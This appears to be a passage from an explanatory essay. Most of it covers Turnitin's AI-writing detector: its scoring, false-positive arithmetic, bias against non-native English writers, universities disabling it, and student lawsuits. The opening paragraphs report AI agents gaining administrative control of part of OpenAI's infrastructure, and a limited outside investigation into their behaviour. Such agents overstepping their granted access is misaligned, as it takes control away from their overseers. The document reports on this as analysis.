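OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The period excluded the following week, when agents gained administrative control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

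Critics objected that an investigation should not be called independent when the company under study decides its scope, supplies the data and can redact the result. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, partly acknowledge this problem. They admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

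The investigators did have some protection. METR took no payment beyond the free credits, and the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without explanation. They wrote that it had not. OpenAI also invited them back twice after they complained of gaps in the data, and the later visits produced some of the most alarming findings. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to make so much public.

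The criticism is strongest about what the investigators could not examine. A company could hide its worst failure by giving outsiders excellent access to a different week only.

### How software scores an essay

Universities have relied on a much simpler tool, a detector of AI-written text that Turnitin launched in April 2023. Many of them already used Turnitin's software to find plagiarism.

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is. After "the cat sat on the", the word "mat" is much more likely than "radiator". AI systems tend to produce likely words, so these detectors treat a long run of them as a sign of AI writing. Other detectors learn from large collections of human and AI text, much as the lie-detecting probes do, and may pick up patterns that nobody can name.

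Turnitin says its detector splits an essay into overlapping passages of a few hundred words and scores each sentence. The teacher sees the percentage of the text that the detector classified as AI-written, so a score of 100% means that it classified all the text this way, not that the essay is certain to be AI-written. This could confuse even universities. Oregon State University's *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* (2023), for example, describes the score as a best guess at the likelihood of AI-written passages.

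Turnitin also did not explain which patterns the detector looks for. Vanderbilt University gave this as one of its reasons for turning the detector off, according to DailyAI's *US colleges discourage use of Turnitin’s AI detection feature* (2023). A teacher who doubts a score can reread the essay but cannot find where the software went wrong.

### Error rates and who gets flagged

Turnitin has put its false-positive rate for whole essays below 1%, and has said that it lets about 15% of AI writing through to keep the rate that low. Suppose that these figures are right and that students submit 150,000 pieces of work in a term:

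| Share written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,275 | 1,485 | 46% |
| 10% | 12,750 | 1,350 | 90% |
| 30% | 38,250 | 1,050 | 97% |

Where AI use is common, a teacher has good reason to think a flagged essay is probably AI-written. But even if AI had written 30% of the work, the detector would still flag more than a thousand pieces in a term that students had written themselves.

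The average rate can also hide large differences between students. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classified 61% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors rarely made this mistake on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. People with a limited English vocabulary use more common words, which makes their writing more predictable. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%, so the detectors were more likely to accept a student's essay after an AI system had rewritten it.

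Turnitin was not among the seven detectors, and the TOEFL essays were short. Turnitin later tested its own detector on essays of at least 300 words and reported false-positive rates of 1.4% for English learners and 1.3% for native speakers. Because Turnitin sells the detector, an outside test on similar essays would be more convincing.

Other independent results vary with the tool and the date. Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools in 2023, including Turnitin's, and found that all were less than 80% accurate. Most errors were AI-written texts that the tools missed. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that a newer commercial detector, Pangram, made very few errors of either kind. Its developer claims one false positive in 10,000, which would mean about 15 honest essays wrongly flagged in every 150,000.

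A university still can't assume that such a rate applies to its own students. Testers can be sure that a person wrote an essay if it dates from before language models were common, but today's students have read a lot of AI text and may imitate it. Many also use software that corrects their grammar or rephrases their sentences, so the question of whether AI wrote their essays may have no yes-or-no answer. Students who want to cheat can run their text through tools designed to evade detectors, while honest students have no reason to.

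### Universities that stopped using the score

Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had processed the year before. Oregon State switched it off that September. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* explains that the university never turned it on, partly because Turnitin gave little detail about how it worked. The University of Alabama's *Turnitin AI writing detection unavailable* gives another reason, that the detector had been checked only against an older version of ChatGPT and was soon out of date. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes similar decisions by Yale and the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

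Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detection software in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, told instructors that the detector had processed 148,547 pieces of work in one term, so even a 1% false positive rate would have produced about 1,485 false flags. That figure assumes students wrote all of the work themselves, but the table shows that it would be similar if some had used AI.

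Davis, a vice provost, also reported that 33% of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's score was the only evidence. The boards decided only that a score could not prove AI use. Some of those students may have used AI, so the 33% is not a false-positive rate.

Some universities dropped Turnitin for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Arcadia University let its contract lapse in June 2026, mainly because new terms allowed Turnitin to train AI on student papers. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports a similar dispute, in which Turnitin denied the accusations. The number of universities that have dropped the detector is therefore a poor measure of how often it is wrong.

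### The case for keeping it as one clue

Some Washington State instructors objected to the cancellation. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a post on the faculty senate's forum, points out that the university already prohibited accusations based on the score alone. Some instructors had used the score to decide when to look further, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. Without it, they would have to find suspicious essays themselves, often in large online courses with a lot of writing.

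This is a reasonable use of an imperfect tool, and it resembles using a verifier model's flags to decide which transcripts to read. If the detector catches 85% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, a flag raises the probability that an essay is AI-written from 10% to 90%. But if a student writes in a style that the detector wrongly flags 20% of the time, a flag raises it only to 32%. The instructor seldom knows which false-positive rate applies to a given student.

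The detector's score is also safer to use with evidence that doesn't share its errors. An instructor who finds the prose bland may be reacting to the same features as the detector, so their suspicion adds little. Davis cites a study in which even people experienced with AI mistook human writing for AI writing at least 4% of the time. Earlier drafts or a conversation in which the student explains the argument provide a more independent check.

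The Washington State figures suggest that a rule against relying on the score alone may not be enough. The rule protected students from being found responsible, but a third of those who faced a hearing over AI still went through the process when an instructor's only evidence was the score.

### Students who contested the result

Orion Newby was in his first semester at Adelphi University in New York when his history professor checked his essay with Turnitin. The score was 100%, according to the law firm Steptoe. The university found that Newby had broken its rules, and he lost an internal appeal. Newsday reports that Adelphi ordered him to attend a workshop on plagiarism. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion.

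Newby had run the essay through two other detectors, which classified it as human writing. The result therefore depended on the choice of tool, as in the Hillary DNA case. But these two classifications are weak evidence of who wrote the essay, because a student who tried several detectors would naturally report the favourable ones.

Newby sued, asking the court to annul the university's finding as arbitrary, according to FindLaw's copy of the ruling. To decide this, the court did not need to establish who had written the essay. The New York judge Randy Sue Marber (2026) ruled in his favour on 28 January in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. She called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. The law firm LCW treats the case as one about fair process and concludes that someone who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

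Other students have had mixed results. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for supposedly AI-written work. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, which also contained fabricated references. The part of the case about references did not depend on a detector, because anyone can check whether a reference exists, and inventing one is misconduct whether a person or an AI system did it.

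### Who bore the cost of an error

A student who is falsely flagged may have to attend a hearing, repeat a course or pay a lawyer, while the university and the vendor lose little unless the student contests the accusation. Contesting it is hard because Turnitin shows the score to instructors but not to students, and a student who wrote an essay in one sitting may have no drafts to produce. Like the subpostmasters accused because of Horizon, these students have to defend themselves against a figure from a system they cannot examine.

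In the Hugging Face investigation, the harm from an error would be spread among everyone who used the findings to judge how dangerous such agents are. Nobody had as strong a personal reason to contest a mistake as Newby did. OpenAI could correct the investigators before publication, but it also had an interest in what they said. Other researchers could criticise the method, but could not repeat the analysis without the full transcripts, which OpenAI controls.

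The investigators still had a better chance than universities do of learning that they were wrong. They corrected their account twice in less than three weeks, and a later team could re-examine the same transcripts with better tools if OpenAI allowed it. Most disputed essays have no fuller record to re-examine. An appeal can clear a student without establishing who wrote the essay, and many students accept a penalty without appealing, so a university cannot tell from its own cases how often the detector was wrong.
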